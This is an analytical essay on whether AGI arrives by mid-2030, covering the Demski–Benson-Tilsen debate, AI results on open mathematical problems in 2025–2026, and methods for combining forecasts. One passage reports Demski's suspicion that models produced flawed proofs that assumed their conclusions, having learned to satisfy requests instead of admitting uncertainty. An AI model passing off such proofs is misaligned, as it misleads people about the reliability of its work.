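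Demski accepts that AGI needs some ideas but expects them to be much easier to find. He agrees that steel doesn't assemble itself into a bridge, but points out that a bridge becomes far more likely once people are trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen grants this but replies that to predict a bridge within a few years, a forecaster must know what the first bridge requires and how much of that nobody has worked out yet. Ideally, the forecaster would also have seen a proof of concept for the core parts. People who don't know when AGI will arrive can still give a wide range of estimates for 2030, so the argument depends mostly on whether researchers already have most of the ideas.

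Benson-Tilsen draws on evolution to explain why he expects several hard ideas. Natural selection acted on genes through their effects over whole lives, so it could favor a change to the brain that helped only after 20 years of learning. AI training mostly rewards short tasks with clear results. He therefore expects AI researchers to find the methods that help with short tasks first, which would produce systems with very uneven abilities. Demski agrees with all of this, and it fits the test results well, but it doesn't show how long the unevenness will last.

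The objection also depends on what AGI means. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defines it by how humanity came to have large effects on the world: people worked out how to work things out, then used what they learned to build powerful things. This report's definition is less demanding, since a person can be a very skilled tax accountant, for example, without ever having an original idea.

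Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary people still use the relevant ability all the time. A child mostly works out for itself what a chair is and only then attaches the word to the concept. He calls such ideas "originary" because the thinker is their source, even if other people had them earlier. If making sense of an unfamiliar workplace takes the same ability, AI would need it for many ordinary jobs. The easier definition of AGI therefore weakens his objection but doesn't remove it.

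### From familiar tasks to novel ones

Benson-Tilsen thinks most arguments for early AGI leave out a premise. People who make these arguments start from the fact that AI can do more and more tasks, and some concede that it does much worse on truly novel ones. They then conclude that companies will soon build systems that succeed at those too. That conclusion requires assuming either that AI's success is already spreading to novel tasks, or that AI can help human researchers reach AGI without being creative itself.

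Demski defended both assumptions. He argued that models are already slightly creative, citing an experiment in which Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, which Demski took as a small case of inferring something new. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a name to elements it already had, which is the easy part of learning a concept.

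Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed partly about what "creative" means. Demski worried that critics apply the word to whatever AI can't do yet and withdraw it once AI succeeds. A very loose definition would make a calculator creative when it multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, while a very strict one can make any solved problem look routine afterwards. Demski's worry is fair, and the best safeguard is to say in advance what would count as creative, as Benson-Tilsen did.

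Another, more specific reason for his doubt was that mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts, discarded combinations and small habits of thought that led to them. A model trained on their papers therefore gets very little information about the process of discovery. Demski agreed that writing reveals little about how the mind works. He thought the dispute might be settled for both of them by knowing whether near-term systems can represent "the important stuff" and whether their training data contains enough of it for them to learn it.

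Demski replies in part by pointing to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model produces its own false starts, and training strengthens the reasoning that worked, so nobody has to write the process down. Demski expects that to keep getting better at proving theorems this way, a model will eventually have to invent new abstractions as it reasons. Benson-Tilsen instead expects models to gain many partial concepts without learning to rebuild them for new situations as people do.

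### How to interpret impressive behavior

Demski's original forecast depended on how far he accepted Benson-Tilsen's "missing update", the lesson that impressive behavior may require less intelligence than people supposed. Demski considered a short timeline and a long one. In the short one, there is no missing update, because fluent conversation does come with most of the rest of intelligence, and present models are crude in the way the first airplanes were. His confidence in early AGI therefore rested partly on that interpretation.

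Demski explained why the recent trend worried him by imagining two people watching water rise behind a dam. The water has risen exponentially for a long time, but it used to be under an inch deep and is now several feet deep. One person fears it will soon overflow. The other replies that it has always risen exponentially and that the dam is very high.

Benson-Tilsen answered that models had improved so quickly because developers had found a way to extract abilities from a huge store of human writing. He thought this method was now fully in use, so it couldn't explain any further acceleration. Other breakthroughs might follow, but he said nobody knows how many or when. Demski replied that the gains from the first breakthrough were still arriving. He also expected it to lead to a second one, by giving researchers AI that could collect and apply everything people have already learned about AI.

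Events since 2025 favor Demski on the narrower question of whether progress would slow once human text ran short. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has kept the length of tasks that AI can complete doubling about every four months. But Benson-Tilsen had allowed for other sources of progress, and we can't tell from the record how many more of them AGI needs.

He made the same point with horses. If the number of horses pulling a carriage doubles from one to two to four to eight, nobody should conclude that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only because people invented engines. Demski broadly agreed but thought the choice of approach had mattered much less in AI than effort and computing power. He claimed that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, do about as well as neural networks when people put equal effort into both.

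### Fixing failures one at a time

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between the two men, compared Demski's optimism to a common mistake about AI safety. An optimist can propose a fix for every danger a critic names and still be killed by one nobody has named. Likewise, Demski could suggest a remedy for each known weakness of language models, but he should expect others that nobody has described.

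Demski replied that safety is hard because the first uncaught failure of a superintelligent system may be fatal, while developers trying to make AI more capable can keep trying after they fail. They don't need a theory of intelligence that covers every weakness in advance. They also don't have to fix every weakness themselves if AI becomes good enough at research to help.

In the comments, Bagiński answered that the weaknesses might have a common source that developers won't fix by removing the symptoms. The stronger objection is that unlimited retries could guarantee success eventually, but Demski needed it by 2030. If developers fix four serious weaknesses a year, they will finish in two and a half years if ten remain, but will need ten years if 40 remain, unless AI speeds up the work.

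Cole Wyeth thought Benson-Tilsen had neglected the models' clearest weakness, that they were very bad at acting on their own. Claude had made terrible decisions running a small vending-machine business, and no model had finished a Pokémon game without help that people adjusted as it played. Wyeth said that competence at such tasks would make him at least 75 percent confident in short timelines, and that time horizons above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind.

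Claude Mythos Preview has since reached a time horizon of 17.4 hours at a 50 percent success rate on METR's tasks, and Claude Fable 5 has finished Pokémon FireRed. METR's tasks are cleaner than most real software work, so Wyeth could reasonably say that his condition isn't fully met. But developers have greatly reduced a weakness that looked fundamental in mid-2025, and they did it without any publicly known breakthrough in the theory of intelligence.

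Demski had a different reply to the possibility of one deep weakness. He once believed that language models need so much text because their design can't represent human concepts properly, so they have to memorize many cases that a person covers with one generalization. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers train language models on roughly the amount of language a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text more times, the researchers reached about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

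Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since GPT-2 was much worse than current models. Demski answered that his old theory would have ruled out even that result, and that the entrants had small budgets. He thought a larger effort might plausibly reach the level of GPT-4. The competition is good evidence against the claim that such models can't learn from human amounts of language, but much weaker evidence that they could learn enough that way to match a leading model.

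### Whether AI research needs creative AI

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of under 4 percent rests on the view that important ideas are rare and hard to produce. Most people never have one, a lucky researcher has one, and a rare genius has several. They take deep knowledge and a long struggle, so giving researchers ten times as much free time won't produce ten times as many. He agrees that AI can speed up research toward AGI, but thinks it probably won't do so by much more than a factor of two.

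Demski questioned the comparison with genius. In his experience, a person can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster by finding several small improvements. AI research also gives quick feedback, because anyone with enough computing power can try an idea and see whether it works. He thinks the field's main problem has been the time it takes to implement ideas. A professor's design for a thinking machine may take successive graduate students 30 years to build. If AI reduced those 30 years to a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected design and learn from the results.

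On this account, the AI needs little creativity. It has to search the existing literature, combine methods correctly and write working code, while people supply the judgement. METR's finding that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic supports the claim about implementation. It doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because he was talking about ideas that he thinks the companies aren't pursuing at all.

A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the missing ideas already exist somewhere in unfinished or forgotten research. Faster programming could uncover them within a few years if they do, but it would help much less if nobody has had them yet. Demski's history of AI makes it credible that they already exist, but he didn't identify a neglected idea that would be enough for AGI.

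### Why Demski ended near 30 percent

Near the end of the dialogue, Demski imagined a fairly conservative path for the next few years, with larger models, better use of tools and longer inputs. He then asked what else would have to happen for AI to set off an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid self-improvement, before 2030.

Developers had made two major changes to their training methods in four years. Training on human ratings led to ChatGPT in 2022, and reinforcement learning produced reasoning models in 2024. At that pace, they would make only one or two more before AI had to become a major help in research. Either those changes would have to turn the 2025 models into research assistants capable of major innovation, or larger training runs would have to do so alone before the money ran out around 2028. Demski said he was not sure this was plausible. He put his probability at about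 30 percent, down from his earlier 50 percent.

Demski lowered his estimate after spelling out what it required, not in response to a new experiment. This is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it gives other people little extra evidence. He had also warned at the start that his timelines depend heavily on whom he has spoken to most recently. He tends to think in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen and in single-digit years after talking to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

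Benson-Tilsen didn't find 30 percent justified either. In his closing remarks, he said that a timeline this short requires both that AGI is close and that companies are making the relevant kind of progress. A forecaster who gives 55 percent to the first claim, and 55 percent to the second if the first is true, gets about 30 percent. Benson-Tilsen had seen no good evidence for either claim. He still wanted reasons to believe that models were slightly creative and that they would become more so within a couple of years.

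In his final defence, Demski described the world two years later, in mid-2027. AI would write programs and do mathematics well enough for an experienced person to rely on it for most of the work, though it still wouldn't be very creative. He gave a 30 percent chance that people with such tools could build strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. In mathematics, something like what he described for mid-2027 happened early.

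### Three predictions

Benson-Tilsen named three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- They wouldn't come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find about as interesting and relevant as those people invent.
- They wouldn't do insightful science on their own.
- They wouldn't match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

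Any prediction that AI has already proved wrong counts against him now. The period he had in mind isn't over, so any that still holds could fail in 2027 or 2028.

### AI and open mathematical problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, had listed these ten as open because he didn't know of the solutions.

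Less than a year later, AI solved some problems that really were open. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered difficult and important. Models had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none.

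Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The original and extra attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The model was very consistent on some problems, disproving one conjecture in all six attempts. The problems it never solved accounted for 172 failed attempts. Repeated attempts with the same model were therefore a poor substitute for a better model.

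By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results OpenAI considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about one in eleven of the problems it was given.

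About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, among those without a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that ruined an argument in one manuscript and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

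A Lean proof removes most doubt about the logic, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) points out about ten earlier OpenAI results. The Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the accompanying paper. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem.

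Even allowing for many errors, AI has now solved research problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve. In 2025, Demski complained that models' proofs often assumed what they were meant to prove, and that newer versions only made such errors harder to spot. He suspected that the models had learned to satisfy the request instead of admitting uncertainty, and that better training could fix this. A proof that passes the proof checker Lean can't contain that error, so developers have at least found a way around the problem.

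### Whether AI has produced new concepts

Before OpenAI's October release, Benson-Tilsen distinguished between proving a hard theorem and inventing a concept that other mathematicians want to use. When a commenter asked whether AI solutions to two Erdős problems had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building further theory on them. Even then, he wouldn't treat it as proof that general intelligence was near.

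There are early signs of such use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that a model's disproof, published in May, of a conjecture about distances between points has already inspired further work. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, had spared him some technical difficulties. But he doubted that anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem without learning any concept from its proof.

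The writing is also an obstacle. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, Infobae reports, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the ones he looked at were better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the solution to one of his favorite problems. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten groups of results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If the other proofs contain valuable new concepts, mathematicians may take years to extract them.

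In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made a larger claim, that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. 72news.ru repeats a report that researchers have verified the proof, but such an important result needs better confirmation. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the claimed proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created. If she is right, even this result fits Benson-Tilsen's view that models can go very far with concepts they got from people.

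His prediction about concepts therefore still holds, but the case for it is weaker than in 2025. Evidence that would overturn it takes much longer to appear than a proof does.

### Whether AI has done science on its own

Some of OpenAI's results reach beyond pure mathematics. Two manuscripts claim to prove the Haldane conjecture, which concerns the energy levels of chains of quantum magnets. The physicist Hal Tasaki had worked on it for nearly 40 years, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. These results, if correct, would count as insightful science by most standards.

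It is harder to say whether the models worked "on their own". An OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly all the October results came from one agent given a single instruction, although some needed several attempts. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on that problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the accusation were true, the solution would be weaker evidence of originality.

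People also usually choose the problems, and choosing a good one can be a large part of the work. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi observes that often the only barrier to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. Two models already available in an ordinary chat window proved one of OpenAI's ten August results once people knew to ask. But Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model itself posed some of the questions in the October release, because those questions are so specific or contradict expert opinion. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

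If the model did pose the questions itself, it came much closer to independent science than a system that answers questions from a list. The prediction is contested for now, but OpenAI could do a lot to settle the dispute by publishing its instructions to the model.

### Learning from less data

Benson-Tilsen's third prediction is easier to state precisely, though he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data instead of 300. He meant that a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40 wouldn't match a leading model.

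A rough calculation shows how demanding that is. Someone who reads 50 books of 100,000 words each year for 30 years reads about 150 million words. Ten times that is 1.5 billion. If a leading model trains on 15 trillion words, it uses 10,000 times as many. A model trained on 300 times less data would still use the equivalent of 500,000 books, so a developer could beat the original prediction without coming close to human learning.

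The BabyLM entries used human amounts of language, but GPT-2 was far behind the leading models of 2025. OpenAI's mathematical result doesn't settle the prediction either, because the company hasn't named the model and outsiders don't know how much data it was trained on. Solving a very hard problem after training on much of the world's mathematics shows great ability, but not that the model learned efficiently.

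| Prediction | Closest result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No stream of interesting new mathematical concepts | Proofs of open problems, with early signs that others build on them | Still holds, but the evidence is slow to appear |
| No insightful science by AI on its own | Claimed results in physics and computer science | Contested |
| No equal performance from 300 times less data | BabyLM models at about the level of GPT-2 | Not shown to have failed |

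### Which results separate the two views

The proofs are evidence for Demski's view, but weaker evidence than their difficulty suggests. He expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a good doctoral student interesting, and AI has reached that level in parts of mathematics. But Benson-Tilsen had already said he expected many gains wherever a computer could work through formal possibilities. Mathematics also gives developers an unusually large supply of checkable answers, so success there is weak evidence of what AI can do in fields without them.

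Evidence that models can create new concepts would distinguish the two views much better. Benson-Tilsen said that models creating interesting concepts, including rediscovering old ones without having copied them, would really shorten his timeline. A developer could test this by removing an important idea and everything that depends on it from the training data, then seeing whether the model reinvents it. A model that matched GPT-4 after reading only ten times as much as a well-read person would shorten his timeline somewhat less. Both tests are better than another set of hard problems because a system that only recombines human knowledge should fail them.

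A forecaster who gives 28 percent has already left a 72 percent chance of failure for any reason, including missing ideas, so simply subtracting the objection from the range of 28 to 49 percent would count it twice. Suppose she would give 4 percent, Benson-Tilsen's estimate, if he is right that key ideas are missing, and 60 percent if he is wrong. Her overall forecast would then be 28 percent if she thought he had a 57 percent chance of being right, 49 percent if she thought he had a 20 percent chance, and 15 percent if she thought he had an 80 percent chance.

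The results of 2026 don't justify that much confidence in either direction. Given the test scores already counted, the new proofs are perhaps 1.2 times as likely if AGI will arrive by mid-2030 as if it won't. The lack of widely used AI concepts is evidence against AGI by then. If such concepts had a 35 percent chance of appearing by now in a world where AGI is near, and 20 percent otherwise, their absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.80, or about 0.8. The two ratios multiply to nearly 1, so the range doesn't change.

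## Combining the evidence into one probability

So far, one line of evidence at a time has moved an estimate of 15 percent to a range of 28 to 49 percent. A forecaster can check that range by building the probability in another way, from two hypotheses. Either present methods plus ordinary improvements are enough to reach AGI, or they are not. Her overall probability is then

*P* = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

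where *q* is her confidence that present methods suffice, *a* is the probability of AGI by mid-2030 if they do, and *b* is the probability if they don't.

Suppose *a* is 80 percent, which leaves a 20 percent chance that progress is too slow, chips run short or someone halts development. Suppose also that *b* is 5 percent, which allows for a small chance that researchers find a new method in time. An overall estimate of 60 percent then requires 73 percent confidence that present methods suffice, and an estimate of 15 percent requires 13 percent confidence. The range of 28 to 49 percent corresponds to 31 to 59 percent confidence.

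### Which input drives the result

The table shows how confident a forecaster must be that present methods suffice, for different values of the other two inputs.

| AGI by mid-2030 if they suffice (*a*) | AGI by mid-2030 if they don't (*b*) | Confidence needed for 15% | Confidence needed for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 13% | 73% |
| 90% | 5% | 12% | 65% |
| 70% | 5% | 15% | 85% |
| 60% | 5% | 18% | 100% |
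| 80% | 1% | 18% | 75% |
| 80% | 15% | 0% | 69% |

Confidence in present methods matters most, because people disagree about it so widely. Raising it from 13 to 73 percent adds 45 percentage points to the forecast. If that confidence stays at 50 percent, raising *a* from 60 to 90 percent adds only 15 points, and raising *b* from 1 to 15 percent adds 7.

But *a* also sets a ceiling on the final probability, so someone who gives 60 percent to AGI arriving in time even if present methods suffice can't end above 60 percent. The 80 percent in the first row is already generous. If there is a 10 percent chance that a deliberate delay pushes AGI past the deadline, *a* reaches 80 percent only if AGI has an 89 percent chance of arriving in time without a delay. If the chance of such a delay is 25 percent, *a* can't be higher than 75 percent.

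Under the mixture, evidence that bears only on whether present methods suffice must have a likelihood ratio of about 18, rather than 8.5, to raise the forecast from 15 to 60 percent, because methods that work in principle may still not produce AGI by 2030.

A forecaster also has to decide what counts as an ordinary improvement. In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen warned against asking whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is "the right paradigm". He argued that AGI might use deep learning in every component and researchers could still be far from knowing how to build it. AGI will also be a computer program, but knowing how to program doesn't tell anyone how to make it. Demski answered with a narrower definition, in which a paradigm is right if its concepts and know-how are adequate to the task, given reasonable time, talent and money.

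If "ordinary improvements" means only larger training runs, *a* is very low, and Demski gave no more than 10 percent on that assumption. If it covers anything researchers might discover, present methods suffice almost by definition, and estimating *a* means answering the original question again. A sensible definition includes changes about as large as reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

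In 2016, Demski gave a 50 percent probability that deep learning could be the right paradigm, because he couldn't decide either way. He later concluded that his real confidence had been lower, since its success surprised him. Combined with the 80 and 5 percent above, a 50 percent probability for present methods gives an overall forecast of 43 percent. A forecaster who is undecided about the methods therefore arrives at a rather high number, provided they have good reason to believe the 80 percent.

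### Multiplying many required steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) divides the path to AGI into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities to reach 0.4 percent. It gives a 60 percent chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms, 40 percent that AI can then learn quickly enough, 16 percent that running it costs less than $25 an hour, and 46 percent that chip and power production grows enough. These four steps and a fifth, for cheap, capable robots, multiply to about 1 percent. The other five steps require the world to avoid derailments such as a war or a pandemic, and their combined probability is 38 percent.

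Much of the reason their estimate is so low is that they define AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. AI could match skilled people at cognitive tasks without robots or low costs. Keeping only their steps for algorithms, learning and derailments gives about 9 percent instead of 0.4 percent.

The method can also produce a low number by itself. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, cites an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance. Multiplied together, these come to less than 2 percent. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets gave 74 percent.

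Yudkowsky's main diagnosis, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), is that each stage's probability must assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. Silver had probably judged the later contests using his original opinion of Trump, not the one he would hold after watching Trump win the earlier ones. The same mistake is easy to make about AGI. Suppose three steps each have a 50 percent chance, and all depend on whether present methods keep improving. If they succeed or fail together, the chance of all three is 50 percent, but multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5 percent.

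A commenter raised this objection to the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, pointing out that cheaper AI and greater chip production tend to go together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed, but replied that their 46 percent estimate for chip production was already conditional on success in the earlier steps and would otherwise be much lower. They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and had tried to avoid it.

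Caution about high probabilities is harder to correct. Ten steps at 95 percent each give a combined probability of 60 percent, while ten at 80 percent give 11 percent. A forecaster who avoids 95 percent because it feels overconfident will get a low answer even if every step is easy. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* gives Yudkowsky's warning that someone who refuses to use such high numbers can drive the probability of anything towards zero. It adds that the markets' estimate of Trump's chance of nomination was roughly equivalent to an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then surviving the party convention. Either figure might have seemed overconfident without a market price to support it.

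Another critic objected that many of the steps weren't strictly necessary, because success in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, if algorithms become far more efficient than the brain, AGI can be affordable without such cheap chips. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average. For independent, bell-shaped quantities, this gives one in 32, but the correct answer is one half.

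In their reply to this critic, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that they did expect AI to surpass the brain at many tasks and that their probabilities were conditional. The critic acknowledged that the paper discussed very efficient algorithms, but still couldn't tell what the earlier 60 and 40 percent represented. On the learning step, the critic thought that 10,000 copies of an AI learning in parallel could cut the time needed at least tenfold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that this works for the board game Go, which a computer can simulate perfectly, but that companies developing self-driving cars have to spend billions on real fleets.

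Using conditional probabilities resolves the objection about correlation, but it doesn't justify including a step that AGI could do without, as the critic rightly argued. The same test of whether AGI needs the step applies to objections about 2030. Learning on the job, for instance, belongs in the chain only if longer inputs and frequent retraining can't replace it.

### Adding many possible routes

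Listing many routes to AGI can inflate a forecast, just as listing many requirements can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if a forecaster slightly overestimates the probability of each route and adds them up, the total will be large regardless of the true probability. If six mutually exclusive routes each have a 5 percent chance, the total is 30 percent. Estimating each at 10 percent doubles the total to 60 percent. People rarely write out the sum. More often they say "the case is disjunctive", meaning that any one of several things would be enough, and leave the overestimate implicit.

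Demski thought the models' failure to generalise might be remedied by better training in intellectual honesty, larger models, the data-saving methods of the BabyLM Challenge, or some combination. If each of the three has an independent 40 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one works is 78 percent. But Benson-Tilsen suspects a deeper cause that none of them would address. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that he is right and all three fail, and that each independently has an 80 percent chance of working if he is wrong. Each remedy still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 50 percent.

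Forecasters can make either mistake in either direction, because every list of requirements is also a list of ways to fail. Eight independent obstacles, each with a 10 percent chance of stopping AGI, leave only a 43 percent chance that nothing does. A forecaster can always lower the estimate by adding another obstacle or raise it by adding another route. It helps to merge items that would succeed or fail for the same reason, then check whether the shorter list gives a similar answer. The two-hypothesis mixture merges items almost as far as possible, but each of its three inputs then depends on a great deal of judgement.

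### Allowing for a mistaken model

A calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this formally for estimates of catastrophic risk, using the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability *if* the argument is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong, so the full estimate is

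probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound + probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed

This correction matters most for extreme estimates. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the ten-step argument is flawed, and that a reader would give AGI by 2043 a 30 percent chance if it is. The estimate rises from 0.4 percent to 3.4 percent, more than eight times as high, and nearly all of the new estimate comes from the possibility of a flaw. The same correction would lower a calculated 60 percent only to 57 percent.

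Running a model thousands of times with different inputs doesn't replace this allowance, because every run shares the model's structure. If the model leaves out a necessary step, all the runs leave it out.

Halstead's cut from 70 to 60 percent for an Automated Coder by January 2030 was an allowance of this kind. He also lowered the model's figure for January 2035, from nearly 90 percent to 80. He did this by judgement, but a mixture can reproduce it. Give the model 80 percent of the weight, and give the other 20 percent to a broader forecast with a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2035:

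0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Writing the cut this way makes it easier to criticise. For example, someone who agrees that the model has a one in five chance of being badly wrong, but would still give AGI by 2030 a 50 percent chance in that case, should lower the 70 percent only to 66.

Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes was smaller than before because the new model is better tested. He made a separate adjustment for the model's assumption that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Data could limit progress more or less than that, but Lifland guessed that modelling it would delay an Automated Coder a little, especially if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data. For the period after an Automated Coder, he adjusted towards faster progress, because AI could also speed up chip design, chip production and the economy in general.

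Kokotajlo used the same model and made almost no allowance for error. He moved his date one month earlier because the world seemed to be advancing at about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and at that rate an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison is useful, but he helped to write both the scenario and the model, so it is a poor check on assumptions they share. An allowance for error should use a forecast that doesn't depend on the model.

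Ord's distribution is a reasonable candidate for the present estimate, since it gives transformative AI about a 20 percent chance within five years and rests on expert disagreement instead of a particular model of AI research. His milestone is somewhat harder to reach than AGI, which makes his figure too low for this forecast, but his five years run a little past mid-2030, which makes it too high. Giving his 20 percent a fifth of the weight lowers the range from 28–49 percent to about 26–43 percent.

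### Broad timelines and early dates

Ord thinks forecasters should go further and adopt "broad timelines", spreading their probability over decades instead of arguing for short or long ones, partly because well-informed people disagree. A forecaster who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that the people who disagree with her see the matter more clearly. Many of them also come from other fields and have evidence that she is poorly placed to judge.

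His other reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is famous for short timelines, but the distribution Ord cites from early 2026 has an 80 percent interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27 percent chance that AI matching top experts will exist by then. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from three to 100 years away. His view had changed little by July, when he said in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that transformative AI was probably a decade away.

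The case against confident precision is strong, but it doesn't settle the probability of AGI by 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution was extremely broad and had its median in 2030, so it put about half of its weight on the first few years and spread the rest over a very long tail. Ord's distribution is just as broad but puts about a fifth of its weight on those years. Both probabilities are consistent with everything Ord says about humility.

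Combining experts' distributions, as Ord suggests, pulls extreme forecasts inward. If three equally credible forecasters give 50, 20 and 5 percent by 2030, their average is 25 percent. Someone who started at 60 percent would have to explain why one of them deserves most of the weight. Someone who started at 1 percent has the same problem, because a one in three chance that the first forecaster is right adds almost 17 points to the average. How much to defer remains a judgement. The commenter on Ord's essay who recommended concentrating on short timelines said that deferring to other people widened his distribution and moved his median later, but not by enough to matter much.

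### What 60 percent and 15 percent each have to claim

A defensible forecast should state its milestone and date, its conditions, its starting probability, the forecaster's confidence that current methods are enough, the observations behind it, and an allowance for error. The table does this for both numbers. It uses the 80 and 5 percent mixture and gives a fifth of the weight to a 20 percent forecast. The evidence row includes an assumed 10 percent chance of a deliberate delay and the modest reduction already made for a chip shortage.

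| Part of the defence | 60 percent | 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone and date | AGI by mid-2030 | The same |
| Conditions | None, so the number includes the chance of a halt | The same |
| Starting probability, before the evidence of 2025 and 2026 | 15% | 15% |
| Strength of evidence needed from that start | About 30 to 1 | About 1.1 to 1 |
| Confidence that present methods suffice | 87% | 12% |
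| Probability before the allowance for error | 70% | 14% |

The evidence on task length, paid work and faster AI research has a combined ratio of about 4 to 8, based on the judgements made for each, which is well short of 30. A forecaster can still reach 60 percent by starting from a higher probability, but even with a ratio of 8 she would have to start at about 16 percent, and the history of AI research doesn't support a figure that high. She could also argue for higher ratios. METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic might justify them for somebody who had read it, but that person would have trouble convincing anyone else.

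Dropping a condition is the easiest way to make 60 percent look better supported than it is. If the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, the current range becomes about 34 to 47 percent after the allowance for error. That is closer to 60 percent, but it is no longer the overall probability of AGI by 2030. A forecast for an Automated Coder instead of AGI has the same problem.

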